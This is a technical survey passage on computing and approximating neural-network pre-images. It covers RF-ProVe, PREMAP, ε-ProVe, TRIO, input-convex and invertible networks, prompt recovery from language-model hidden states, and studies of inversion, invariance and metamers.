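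ε-ProVe often returns thousands of boxes, because it has to keep cutting along the boundary. RF-ProVe, the method of *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aims for fewer:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain and run the network on each.
2. Train many decision trees on random selections of these inputs. A decision tree compares one input coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it divides the domain into boxes, called leaves. The trees make at most five comparisons in a row.
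3. From each tree, take the leaves in which every training point leads to the target.
4. If a leaf contains at least n training points, accept it. Otherwise draw n new points inside it, and accept it only if all of them lead to the target.
5. Remove boxes that lie entirely inside others, and estimate with 10,000 random points how much of the pre-image the rest cover. Stop if this is enough, or else continue with the next tree.

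The experiments use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 points per box. The test also rejects many good boxes. A box that is correct over 99.9 per cent of its volume passes only a quarter of the time.

The filter in step 4 matters because small leaves can look pure by chance. Without it, the share of wrong inputs rose from 0.3 to about 3.5 per cent for both the lunar lander and the formation-flight network, and the number of boxes more than doubled. For the cart-pole, the share of wrong inputs rose only from 0.3 to 0.39 per cent.

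### Does the confidence hold for all boxes together?

The tolerance rule applies to one box at a time, so a program that tests 1,024 bad boxes with δ = 0.001 has up to a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one. ε-ProVe allows for this by sampling about 3,250 points per box to give 99.9 per cent confidence about up to 10,000 boxes at once, with R = 0.995. An exact check of 252 boxes from one network found violations in only two. Both boxes were tiny, and the violations made up less than 0.05 per cent of each, while the guarantee allows 0.5 per cent.

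RF-ProVe's proof applies the rule for a single box to the whole collection, without adjusting for the number of boxes. The paper's figure of under 1.5 million test points for 1,024 boxes matches the single-box requirement of 1,379 points each. Dividing δ by the number of boxes fixes this and only about doubles the requirement, to 2,761 points per box, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Two other steps need repair. The rule assumes that the box is fixed before the test points are drawn. A leaf that already contains 1,379 training points skips the new test, but its borders were chosen so that those points would all lead to the target. Drawing new points for every leaf would solve this. The proof also adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they never overlapped, but they may. If ten boxes share the same correct core and each adds its own strip of wrong inputs, the wrong share of the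 union can be almost ten times that of a single box.

The paper also has a theorem about coverage, which assumes that the pre-image consists of finitely many axis-aligned boxes that are not too thin. The example network violates this assumption because its pre-image has diagonal edges. The theorem also requires enough training points to fill every cell of a fine grid. With four inputs and cells 1/32 as long as the domain, which is the precision of the trees used, it would take more than 1.4 billion points instead of 20,000. The paper therefore reports a Monte Carlo estimate of coverage, as PREMAP does. Given the hardness results, a theorem that guarantees coverage would almost certainly need an exponential number of points.

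### Results against PREMAP and ε-ProVe

The paper compares the programs on four tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for PREMAP. The target coverage was 90 per cent for the aircraft and formation-flight networks and 75 per cent for the other two.

| Task | Program | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
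| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Formation flight | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
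| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's measured errors stay below the permitted 0.5 per cent, so the gaps in the proof caused no visible harm in these tests. RF-ProVe has its largest advantage on formation flight, where PREMAP did not reach the target and ε-ProVe had memory problems. On the cart-pole and the lunar lander, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe but returned more boxes.

The zeros in the PREMAP rows are proved, so the times are for methods that produce different kinds of result. The paper cites PREMAP2 but compares RF-ProVe only with the older PREMAP. It also describes all the methods as using axis-aligned boxes, but PREMAP's regions are general polytopes, which can each take more numbers to specify than a box.

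### Finding violations to train on

A training algorithm that needs examples of a network's mistakes can use the boxes even if they come with no guarantee. Clement and colleagues apply this idea to safety certificates. A certificate is a network V that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a robot arm, and marks a state as safe if V(x) ≤ 0. Every marked state must meet two conditions: it breaks no safety rule, and the controller's next state is also marked. A system that starts in a marked state then stays safe forever. The marked states that violate either condition form a pre-image, and the certificate is correct exactly when this pre-image is empty.

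An earlier method by Yang and colleagues searches for violations one at a time by following gradients, and trains V on those it finds. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier checks the certificate. If the search missed a violation, the slow verifier has to find it, and the cycle starts again. Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with decision trees like those of RF-ProVe, which enclose whole regions of violations. The program samples states from these regions, checks each one and trains on the real violations. A state in a region that isn't a violation therefore wastes only a little time, and the final certificate still has to pass the exact verifier.

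The table gives averages over three random starts. "Coverage" is the share of the truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe.

| Task | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, regions | Time, gradient search | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
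| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |
| Model racing car | none in 150 min | 61.6% | none in 150 min | 1,729 s |

Coverage improved most clearly for the robot arm and the racing car. The other differences are at most a little over one standard deviation. With three runs per task, the times are also rough. For the robot arm, the gradient method's time had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

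For the pendulum, plain random sampling did nearly as well as using the regions, taking 1,934 training steps instead of 1,563. For the robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 steps, while using the regions produced one after about 2,100. This would be expected if violations become rare as training proceeds, since uniform samples would then seldom hit them.

Clement and colleagues also used the racing car's certificate as a shield that overrides the driving program whenever the next state would leave the marked set. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the driving program alone crashed every time, the backup controller alone crashed four times, and the shielded car never crashed. Five clean runs are weak evidence because, by the tolerance rule, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate is below 45 per cent. The verifier's proof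 is stronger, but it applies to a simplified model of the car in which the free space on either side stays constant.

### Frequency, attackers and slanted boundaries

As with the traffic-sign patches, a share of the volume can differ from the share of inputs met in use. The tolerance rule also applies when the test points are drawn from the distribution of those inputs, and R is then a share of real situations. But this requires knowing that distribution, and the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change.

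When the input distribution is known, proof is sometimes possible too, as it was for ProbSpec. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also proves boxes entirely safe or entirely unsafe and divides the rest, for inputs with normally distributed noise. Unlike ProbSpec, it uses decision trees trained mostly on samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe to place the cuts, and it divides the most probable undecided box first.

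For nine ACAS Xu networks, the proven lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart after at most six and a half minutes. A program that halved the longest side of each box did not finish any of the nine within two hours. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still performs worse as the number of inputs grows.

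Attackers are a harder problem for sampling, because they look for the exceptions that the tolerance rule permits. ε-ProVe would have a more than 99 per cent chance of accepting the whole domain of the three-input network described above, even though that domain contains violations. In high dimensions, a region with a small share of the volume can still span most of the domain in every direction. With 22 inputs, a box whose sides are 78 per cent as long as those of the full box takes up less than 0.5 per cent of its volume.

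More points help, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − R). To limit the wrong share to one in a million with δ = 0.001, each box needs 6.9 million points. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, 2018) uses multi-level splitting, which is more efficient. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, for example by first finding inputs that come fairly close to a violation and then searching among those for closer ones. Six steps with a probability of 1/10 each are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. Any violation the search finds is certain, but if it finds none, the result is again only statistical. Against an attacker, it is better to pass the sampled boxes to a verifier, as Li and colleagues do. RF-ProVe's 22 boxes for the cart-pole would take only 22 such checks, plus further cuts wherever a check fails.

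Boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly, which is already a weakness of ProbSpec, and the fit gets worse with more inputs. For example, one inequality exactly describes the slanted boundary of the set in which N inputs between 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, but the largest box inside that set has sides of length 1/N. The box fills N!/Nᴺ of the set, which is half for two inputs and 0.24 per cent for eight. Clement and colleagues blame their boxes for the cart-pole result, where the boundary of the violations is curved.

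*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* defends RF-ProVe by arguing that boxes are easier to compute and interpret than unions of half-spaces. It also reports coverage above 75 per cent on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, with the permitted error raised to 5 per cent. Each box comes from at most five comparisons, so in a 30-input problem it leaves at least 25 inputs unrestricted. Such a box can be both large and nearly pure only if a few inputs largely decide the output within it, which may not be true of other networks. The tolerance rule also works for any other set from which a program can draw random points, including a polytope with slanted sides.

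## Networks whose pre-images are simple

The approximations so far start from an already trained network. One can instead choose an architecture whose pre-images are simple. Any such architecture restricts either the functions that the network can learn or the targets for which the pre-image is simple. In language models, the simplicity comes from the inputs, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length.

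### Invertible networks

An invertible network reaches every output from exactly one input, so the pre-image of a single output is a single point. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, build such networks from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input:

y = x + g(x).

The correction must be a contraction, meaning that if two inputs are a distance r apart, their corrections differ by at most Lr, for some fixed L below 1. The corrections then cannot cancel the difference between the inputs, so two different inputs never share an output. The inverse has no formula, but one can compute it by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x). Each replacement multiplies the error by at most L. For g(x) = ReLU(x)/2 and y = 3, this gives 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value, 2.

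This reduces accuracy only slightly. Behrmann and colleagues enforce the contraction by keeping a measure of each layer's weights, the spectral norm, below a constant c. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 6.69 per cent without the limit, 6.78 per cent with c = 0.9 and 8.71 per cent with c = 0.5. Inverting 100 images took less than a second.

An invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs, and a classifier with ten scores has far fewer, so only the part that turns the image into features is invertible. Behrmann and colleagues also pad the three colour channels with zeros to make 16. Almost every feature vector therefore comes from a padded input whose extra channels are not all zero, and such an input isn't an image.

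Invertibility also doesn't make questions about sets easy. Let f be the example network, and add a third input z:

F(x1, x2, z) = (x1, x2, z + 0.4 f(x1, x2)).

The correction 0.4 f(x1, x2) is a contraction with Lipschitz constant L = 0.8, because f changes at most twice as fast as its input. The inverse is easy to compute, since the output (a, b, c) comes from the input (a, b, c − 0.4 f(a, b)). But the inputs with z = 0 whose third output is at least 0.4 are exactly those with f(x1, x2) ≥ 1, and describing that set takes at least three polytopes.

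The question becomes NP-hard if we replace f with Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT network, scaled down to make it a contraction. We then ask whether the third output can reach the scaled-down value of n/2 when z ranges from −1 to 0. It can only if z = 0 and the other inputs satisfy the formula. So deciding whether a restricted pre-image is empty remains NP-hard for invertible networks, even though inverting any single output is easy.

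Invertibility makes it easy to find members of an unrestricted pre-image, by picking any point in the target and inverting it. The limit on L also guarantees that if an input's output lies inside the target at a distance r from the edge, all inputs within r/(1 + L) of that input lead to the target too. For several blocks, r is divided by 1 + L once per block. Behrmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 54 blocks. With c = 0.9 and three layers per block, L is at most 0.729, and the guaranteed distance is r divided by about 7 trillion.

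Normalizing flows are invertible networks that model probabilities. A flow F maps data to points z with a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, and the density of the data is

p(x) = pz(F(x)) × |det JF(x)|,

where the second factor measures how much F stretches volumes near x. This gives the density at any point. The probability of a whole set of inputs, such as all those that get a certain label, is an integral over that set, and the formula doesn't say where the set lies.

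### Input-convex networks

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build networks with a single output that is a convex function of the input. Each layer computes

h′ = α(Wh + Sx + b),

where h is the output of the previous layer and x is the network's input. No entry of W may be negative, and α must be convex and never decrease, as is true of ReLU. The weights S can have any sign. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying α keeps it convex, so the property carries through to the output.

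The set of inputs with f(x) ≤ c, called a sublevel set, is then convex, because f cannot rise above c between two points where it is at most c. The example network has this form, which is why the pre-image of y ≤ 1 was a single polytope.

For ReLU networks of this kind, solving one linear program determines whether a sublevel set is empty. The program replaces each h = ReLU(z) with the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These allow values of h that are too large, but larger values can only raise the output. If any permitted values give an output of at most c, the true values for the same input do too.

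The extra variables also shorten the description of the pre-image. The polytope |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1 has 2ⁿ faces, but it can be described with n extra variables t1, …, tn and 2n + 1 inequalities: ti ≥ xi and ti ≥ −xi for every i, and t1 + … + tn ≤ 1.

The opposite target, f(x) ≥ c, is still hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella's network, which adds up |xi − xj| over the edges of a graph, is input-convex if all edges have weight 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, its largest value is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split into two groups, which is NP-hard to find. Classification is no easier, since it depends on the difference between two labels' scores, which need not be convex even if both scores are.

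*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proves that input-convex ReLU networks can approximate any convex function with bounded slope on a closed, bounded domain. Convexity is therefore essentially the only restriction on what these networks can approximate, but many tasks are not convex. For example, if a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right but not by going straight, the safe steering angles form two separate intervals, which cannot be a sublevel set of an input-convex network.

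Amos and colleagues also propose networks that are convex in only some of their inputs, so the sublevel set is convex once the other inputs are fixed. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) puts an invertible map in front of a convex network, so the sublevel sets can be curved but must still be connected. The original design is still used where convexity is acceptable. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) uses it for surrogates, which are fast approximations of a slower model.

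### TRIO: unions of ellipsoids

TRIO, the method of Hess and Feuerriegel, allows disconnected sublevel sets. Its predictor is the minimum of Q components:

F(x) = min over r of [βr + φr(dr(x))], with dr(x) = √((x − cr)ᵀAr(x − cr)).

The term dr is a distance from the centre cr, stretched by the matrix Ar so that all points within a given distance form an ellipsoid. The function φr starts at 0, always increases and grows without limit. It can be any neural network that meets these conditions. All these parts are learned from data by ordinary training.

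The proof that every sublevel set is a union of ellipsoids takes three steps:

1. A minimum is at most g exactly when at least one component is. So F(x) ≤ g means that βr + φr(dr(x)) ≤ g for some r.
2. If βr > g, component r can never satisfy this, because φr is never negative.
3. Otherwise there is exactly one radius Rr with φr(Rr) = g − βr. Since φr is increasing, the condition is equivalent to dr(x) ≤ Rr, which describes an ellipsoid.

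However complicated φr is, it enters the pre-image only through a single number, Rr.

As an example with two inputs, let component 1 have β1 = 0, its centre at (0, 0), the ordinary distance and φ1(d) = d². Let component 2 have β2 = 1, its centre at (4, 0), the distance √((x1 − 4)² + 4x2²) and φ2(d) = d + d³. Then:

| Target | R1 | R2 | Pre-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| F ≤ −1 | none | none | empty |
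| F ≤ 0.5 | 0.71 | none | one disc |
| F ≤ 3 | 1.73 | 1 | a disc and a separate ellipse |
| F ≤ 11 | 3.32 | 2 | a disc and an ellipse that overlap |

For g = 3, the second radius solves d + d³ = 2. The ellipse extends from x1 = 3 to x1 = 5, and the disc ends at 1.73. The largest x1 in the pre-image is therefore 5, the larger of the two pieces' maxima. Hess and Feuerriegel give a formula for the best point in each ellipsoid under any linear objective, so optimising over the whole pre-image takes one evaluation per component.

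### Tests with two and five inputs

The first test used the Six-Hump Camel function, a polynomial of two variables with several valleys. TRIO computed its pre-image for one target in 0.01 seconds. The overlap between this set and the true pre-image was 96 per cent of the area of their union. PREMAP2, applied to a ReLU network with about as many parameters, covered 80 per cent of that network's pre-image after 228 seconds.

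PREMAP2 is a weak baseline here because it is designed for networks too large for exact methods, and this ReLU network had only two inputs and 85 hidden neurons. At the speed Vincent and Schwager reported for their oscillator network, exact marching would probably finish within a few minutes. TRIO would still be much faster, but it only works on networks built for it.

In the second test, the networks learned functions on a disc, each with 4 to 12 valleys around the centre. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area.

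| Network | Error, 4 valleys | Overlap, 4 valleys | Error, 12 valleys | Overlap, 12 valleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.0017 | 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.75 |
| ReLU | 0.0068 | 0.98 | 0.046 | 0.68 |
| Input-convex | 0.315 | 0.38 | 0.197 | 0.37 |
| TRIO | 0.0019 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.84 |

The input-convex network fails because it cannot represent separate valleys. TRIO does well, but a function made of valleys suits it because its components are bowls. The tanh network's average error for 12 valleys is also a poor summary of its results, since the standard deviation across ten runs is almost twice the mean.

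In the third test, the five inputs were the amounts of renewable power fed into a simulated electricity grid at different places. The aim was to maximise the total without overloading the grid, using a network's prediction of the load as the constraint. TRIO found the best point of its learned model in 0.007 seconds. Its solutions averaged 109.5 megawatts, and all were safe in the simulator. A tanh network with a local optimiser took 0.22 seconds and reached 112.0 megawatts, also safely. It could do better without a guarantee because TRIO's optimum was guaranteed only for TRIO's own model.

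### How many ellipsoids a function needs

Hess and Feuerriegel prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function f on a bounded, closed domain to within any error ε. One predictor works for all targets at once:

{f ≤ g} ⊆ {F ≤ g} ⊆ {f ≤ g + ε}.

The proof places narrow bowls at closely spaced centres, each with its lowest point near the graph of f. If f has a limited slope, the error shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d is the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore requires 2ᵈ times as many components, which is 4 times as many with two inputs, 32 times with five and about a million times with 20.

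That is only an upper limit on what TRIO needs, but some simple functions do need exponentially many components. Consider

f(x) = −(|x1| + … + |xn|), with every input between −1 and 1.

A ReLU network computes f with 2n neurons. At each of the 2ⁿ corners of the box, f is −n. The midpoint of two corners has at least one coordinate equal to 0, so f is at least −n + 1 there. Suppose that F is everywhere within 1/2 of f, and choose the target F ≤ −n + 1/2. Its pre-image contains every corner but no midpoint of two corners. Ellipsoids are convex, so one that contained two corners would also contain their midpoint, and each corner therefore needs its own ellipsoid. TRIO makes the pre-image easier to compute, but it can need exponentially many components to represent the function. With 30 inputs, it needs more than a billion components, while the ReLU network needs 60 neurons. More flexible functions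 φr would not reduce the number of components.

The simple form also applies only to targets F ≤ g. The set F > g is everything outside the ellipsoids, and deciding whether any of it lies in a given box is NP-hard. 3-SAT reduces to this problem on the box where all inputs lie between 0 and 1. For each variable in the formula, a flat ellipsoid can cover all points in the box where that coordinate is close to neither 0 nor 1. For each clause, another ellipsoid can cover the corners that violate it and the points near them. Some point in the box remains uncovered exactly when the formula has a solution.

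TRIO has a single output. With several outputs, each with its own limit, the pre-image consists of intersections of ellipsoids, one from each output. Ten outputs with 128 components each give up to 128¹⁰ combinations, about 10²¹. A classifier compares outputs with each other, and that condition can't be written as a separate limit on each output.

The pre-image is exact only for the learned function F. If F differs from the true function by at most ε everywhere, the set F ≤ g − ε lies inside the true pre-image and the set F ≤ g + ε contains it. These inclusions require a bound on the largest error, but the tests measure average errors on samples. For the electricity grid, Hess and Feuerriegel chose a threshold so that at most 0.1 per cent of the overloaded cases in a validation set would pass.

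### Language models and their finite set of prompts

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The pre-image of any set of outputs is therefore a finite list of prompts, and in principle one could find it by trying every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of length 10. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about 3 × 10²¹ years.

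The pre-image of a single internal state is much simpler. A language model predicts the next token from its hidden state at the last token, which is a list of numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, so each state has at most one prompt in its pre-image.

The layers of a language model are not injective on continuous inputs, but a map that is not injective on continuous inputs can still be injective on a finite set. For example, the function w1x1 + w2x2 sends whole lines in the plane to the same number. But if x1 and x2 are whole numbers between 0 and 100 and we draw w1 and w2 at random, then with probability one no two points give the same number, because a collision requires the ratio of w1 to w2 to be one of finitely many values.

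Nikolaou and colleagues extend this idea to transformers. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a function of the model's weights. If all parts of the model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, that function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial weights therefore also give them different hidden states, with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with no volume, so this remains true after any finite number of steps. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not real-analytic.

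The theorem also assumes real numbers, while transformers use a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues note in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.61 bits, so there are more prompts of 4,200 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of these prompts must produce the same hidden state.

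Such collisions seem hard to find by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found none. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found none at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart also became less well separated in longer contexts.

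### Recovering one prompt and describing a set of prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. In these models, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT therefore tries tokens for the first position until one produces the known state, keeps that token and moves on to the second. A prompt of 10 tokens takes at most 500,000 trials instead of 10⁴⁷. SIPIT used gradients to suggest likely tokens and recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

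*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SIPIT as if it needed only the last hidden state. The theorem implies that this state determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recover text from GPT-2's last layer with a search that treats tokens as continuous vectors. Their method is slower than SIPIT but makes failed recoveries detectable.

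Most hidden states have no prompt that produces them, because a finite set of prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies this to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states directly. It proves that steered states almost surely have an empty pre-image.

These results don't describe the set of prompts that lead to a given kind of answer, such as a refusal or harmful advice. Such a kind of answer corresponds to a region of hidden states, which can contain the states of any number of prompts, while injectivity limits only how many prompts share a single point. Even for the simplest kind of answer, the most probable next token, pre-images can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length 10, so some token must be the most probable next token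 for at least about 2 × 10⁴² of them.

An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The extension also concerns one exact list of probabilities, which contains much more information than an answer in words. *PTP* (2026) trains a second model to reconstruct prompts from a language model's outputs. The reconstructed prompts often preserve the meaning even when they miss the exact wording, but each is at best one member of the pre-image.

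## What pre-images show about trained networks

A pre-image can show that a claim holds for all inputs of some kind, for example that every state in a region leads to the same action, or that no input produces a negative output. People who want to know what a network has learned usually look at examples or heat maps, which can't support such claims. An example shows only that some input leads to a given output. A heat map colours each pixel by its estimated importance for a prediction, and describes only how the network responds around one image.

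Most studies of large networks have looked for single members of a pre-image, because a gradient search can find these even when computing the whole set is intractable.

### Images reconstructed from a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph survives in each layer of an image classifier. They ran the network on a photograph x0 and recorded its code Φ(x0), the list of numbers that the layer produces. They then searched for another image with the same code by minimising

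‖Φ(x) − Φ(x0)‖² / ‖Φ(x0)‖² + λR(x).

The first term is 0 exactly when x belongs to the pre-image of the code. R penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient.

Mahendran and Vedaldi computed approximate pre-images for 100 photographs at every layer of a network trained on 1.2 million images. Pre-images from the first few layers looked almost the same as the original photograph, and those from later convolutional layers were increasingly blurred. The last layer has only 1,000 numbers, but some parts of the object were still recognisable in its pre-images. For a photograph of a flamingo, the search produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes, so the network evidently keeps little information about how many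 flamingos there are and where they stand.

The penalty R strongly affects what these pictures look like. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the distance between the codes of the original and reconstructed images as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of different photographs. For the last layer, this was 8.5 per cent with the penalty they preferred for its clear pictures and 5.3 per cent, a closer match, with a penalty 100 times weaker. However, they report that accurate inversions with a much weaker penalty barely resembled natural images. Images that look natural and images that don't both lie close to the pre-image, and the penalty determines which kind the search finds.

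One can also train a second network to reconstruct the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours this way, even from the predicted class probabilities alone. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes such a network as predicting the "expected pre-image", a weighted average of all natural images that could have produced the code. This average may fall outside the pre-image, because the pre-image may not be convex.

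### Inputs that a network treats as the same

A good classifier can have large pre-images, because it should ignore differences in lighting, for example. Mahendran and Vedaldi's network turns 154,587 colour values into 1,000 numbers, so it has to discard some information. A large pre-image becomes a problem when it contains inputs that people would label differently. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls these invariance-based adversarial examples. In an ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, a change that people consider irrelevant alters the network's label.

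Test data may never reveal the problem. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It ignores the last coordinate and outputs "small" if the other 99 form a vector shorter than 5.5. It misclassifies a point on the large sphere only if the last coordinate is beyond ±8.35, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁶ for a random point. But the pre-image of "small" is an infinitely long cylinder. Changing only the last coordinate can move any point from the small sphere to the large one, and the classifier will still output "small". Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can reach perfect accuracy on sampled points.

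For images, they built an invertible network F with as many outputs as inputs. The first outputs, zs, are the class scores, and the remaining ones, zn, play no part in the decision. The pre-image of a given list of scores is therefore exactly

{F⁻¹(zs, zn) : zn arbitrary}.

This works for a full-sized classifier of photographs. The classifier's error rate was 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet50, two standard networks.

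Jacobsen and colleagues combined zs from one photograph with zn from another and computed the input that produces both. This input looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search found similar images for a standard network, with approximately equal scores, so invertibility does not cause this effect.

An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that the cause lies in training. A separate classifier given only the unused outputs zn misclassified 0.34 per cent of the test images, compared with 0.39 per cent for the network's own scores. The unused outputs identified the digit just as well, but ordinary training did not require the network to use that information. Jacobsen and colleagues then added a penalty for any information about the label in zn. The error rate from zn rose to 27.7 per cent, while that of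 the scores stayed at 0.38 per cent. Changing zn now altered the style of the handwriting but no longer turned one digit into another.

They also tested the penalty on images with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. When they removed this pixel from the test images, the invertible network's error rate was 57 per cent after ordinary training and 35 per cent with the penalty. The penalty clearly helped, but the network still relied heavily on the pixel.

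### Metamers

In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them. They started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer, and therefore every later layer, responded as it did to a natural image or sound. They accepted a metamer only if the layer's responses to it and to the original were far more similar than its responses to random pairs of natural stimuli, and the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

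About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard image classifiers, people's recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance at the end. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word out of 793 possibilities. Many metamers from the late layers looked or sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognize.

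Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers easier to recognise. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search, much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, helped less than adversarial training.

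*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the apparently opposite result that training for robustness to small changes makes classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the pre-image. Jacobsen searched for the worst input within a small distance of a given image, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise. If a network is trained to keep its output the same under all small changes, its output will also stay the same when a small change turns the image into something else.

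Feather and colleagues also found that how well other networks recognise a network's metamers is a good predictor of how well people recognise them. When people fail, other networks tend to fail too. This suggests that a network treats many inputs as equivalent for reasons that are peculiar to that network and have little to do with the task.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) estimates the boundary of the set of images that look the same to a person. The program changes an image step by step in directions taken from three layers of a network, and adjusts the changes according to whether the participant can still tell the new image from the original. It estimates the boundary in 18 directions, out of the many thousands in which an image can vary. People were less sensitive to changes in low-level features than in high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches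 human vision less well in its early layers, whereas Feather and colleagues saw recognition fail in the late ones. The two studies tested different abilities, though, since people can recognise an object in an image that clearly differs from the original.

In searches inside networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi found sketches of the original object, Jacobsen and colleagues found photographs of something else, and Feather and colleagues found noise. The pre-images of late layers can evidently contain all three, but the searches used different starting points or penalties, and none of the experiments measured how much of the pre-image each kind of input makes up.

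### A parabola beyond its training data

Forets and Schilling trained a network to approximate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20. The network outputs values from 100 to 105 in two intervals, near x = −79 and x = 70, whereas the parabola takes those values near x = ±45.

The published weights explain the difference. A ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces, and this one has its outermost bends at about x = −10.7 and x = 13.2, well inside the training interval. Beyond them it continues in straight lines with slopes of about −1.41 and 1.65. The parabola has these slopes at x = −14.1 and x = 16.5, near the middle of the data that each line had to fit. But the parabola keeps getting steeper, with a slope of about 4.5 by the time it reaches 100, so the network reaches the same output only much farther from zero. The two intervals are not mirror images because nothing in the training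 forces the two lines to be equally steep.

The error grows further out. The parabola reaches 1,000 at x = 141, while the right-hand line reaches it only at about x = 610. More training samples between −20 and 20 would not fix this, because the output of any ReLU network eventually follows a straight line, which a parabola will outgrow.

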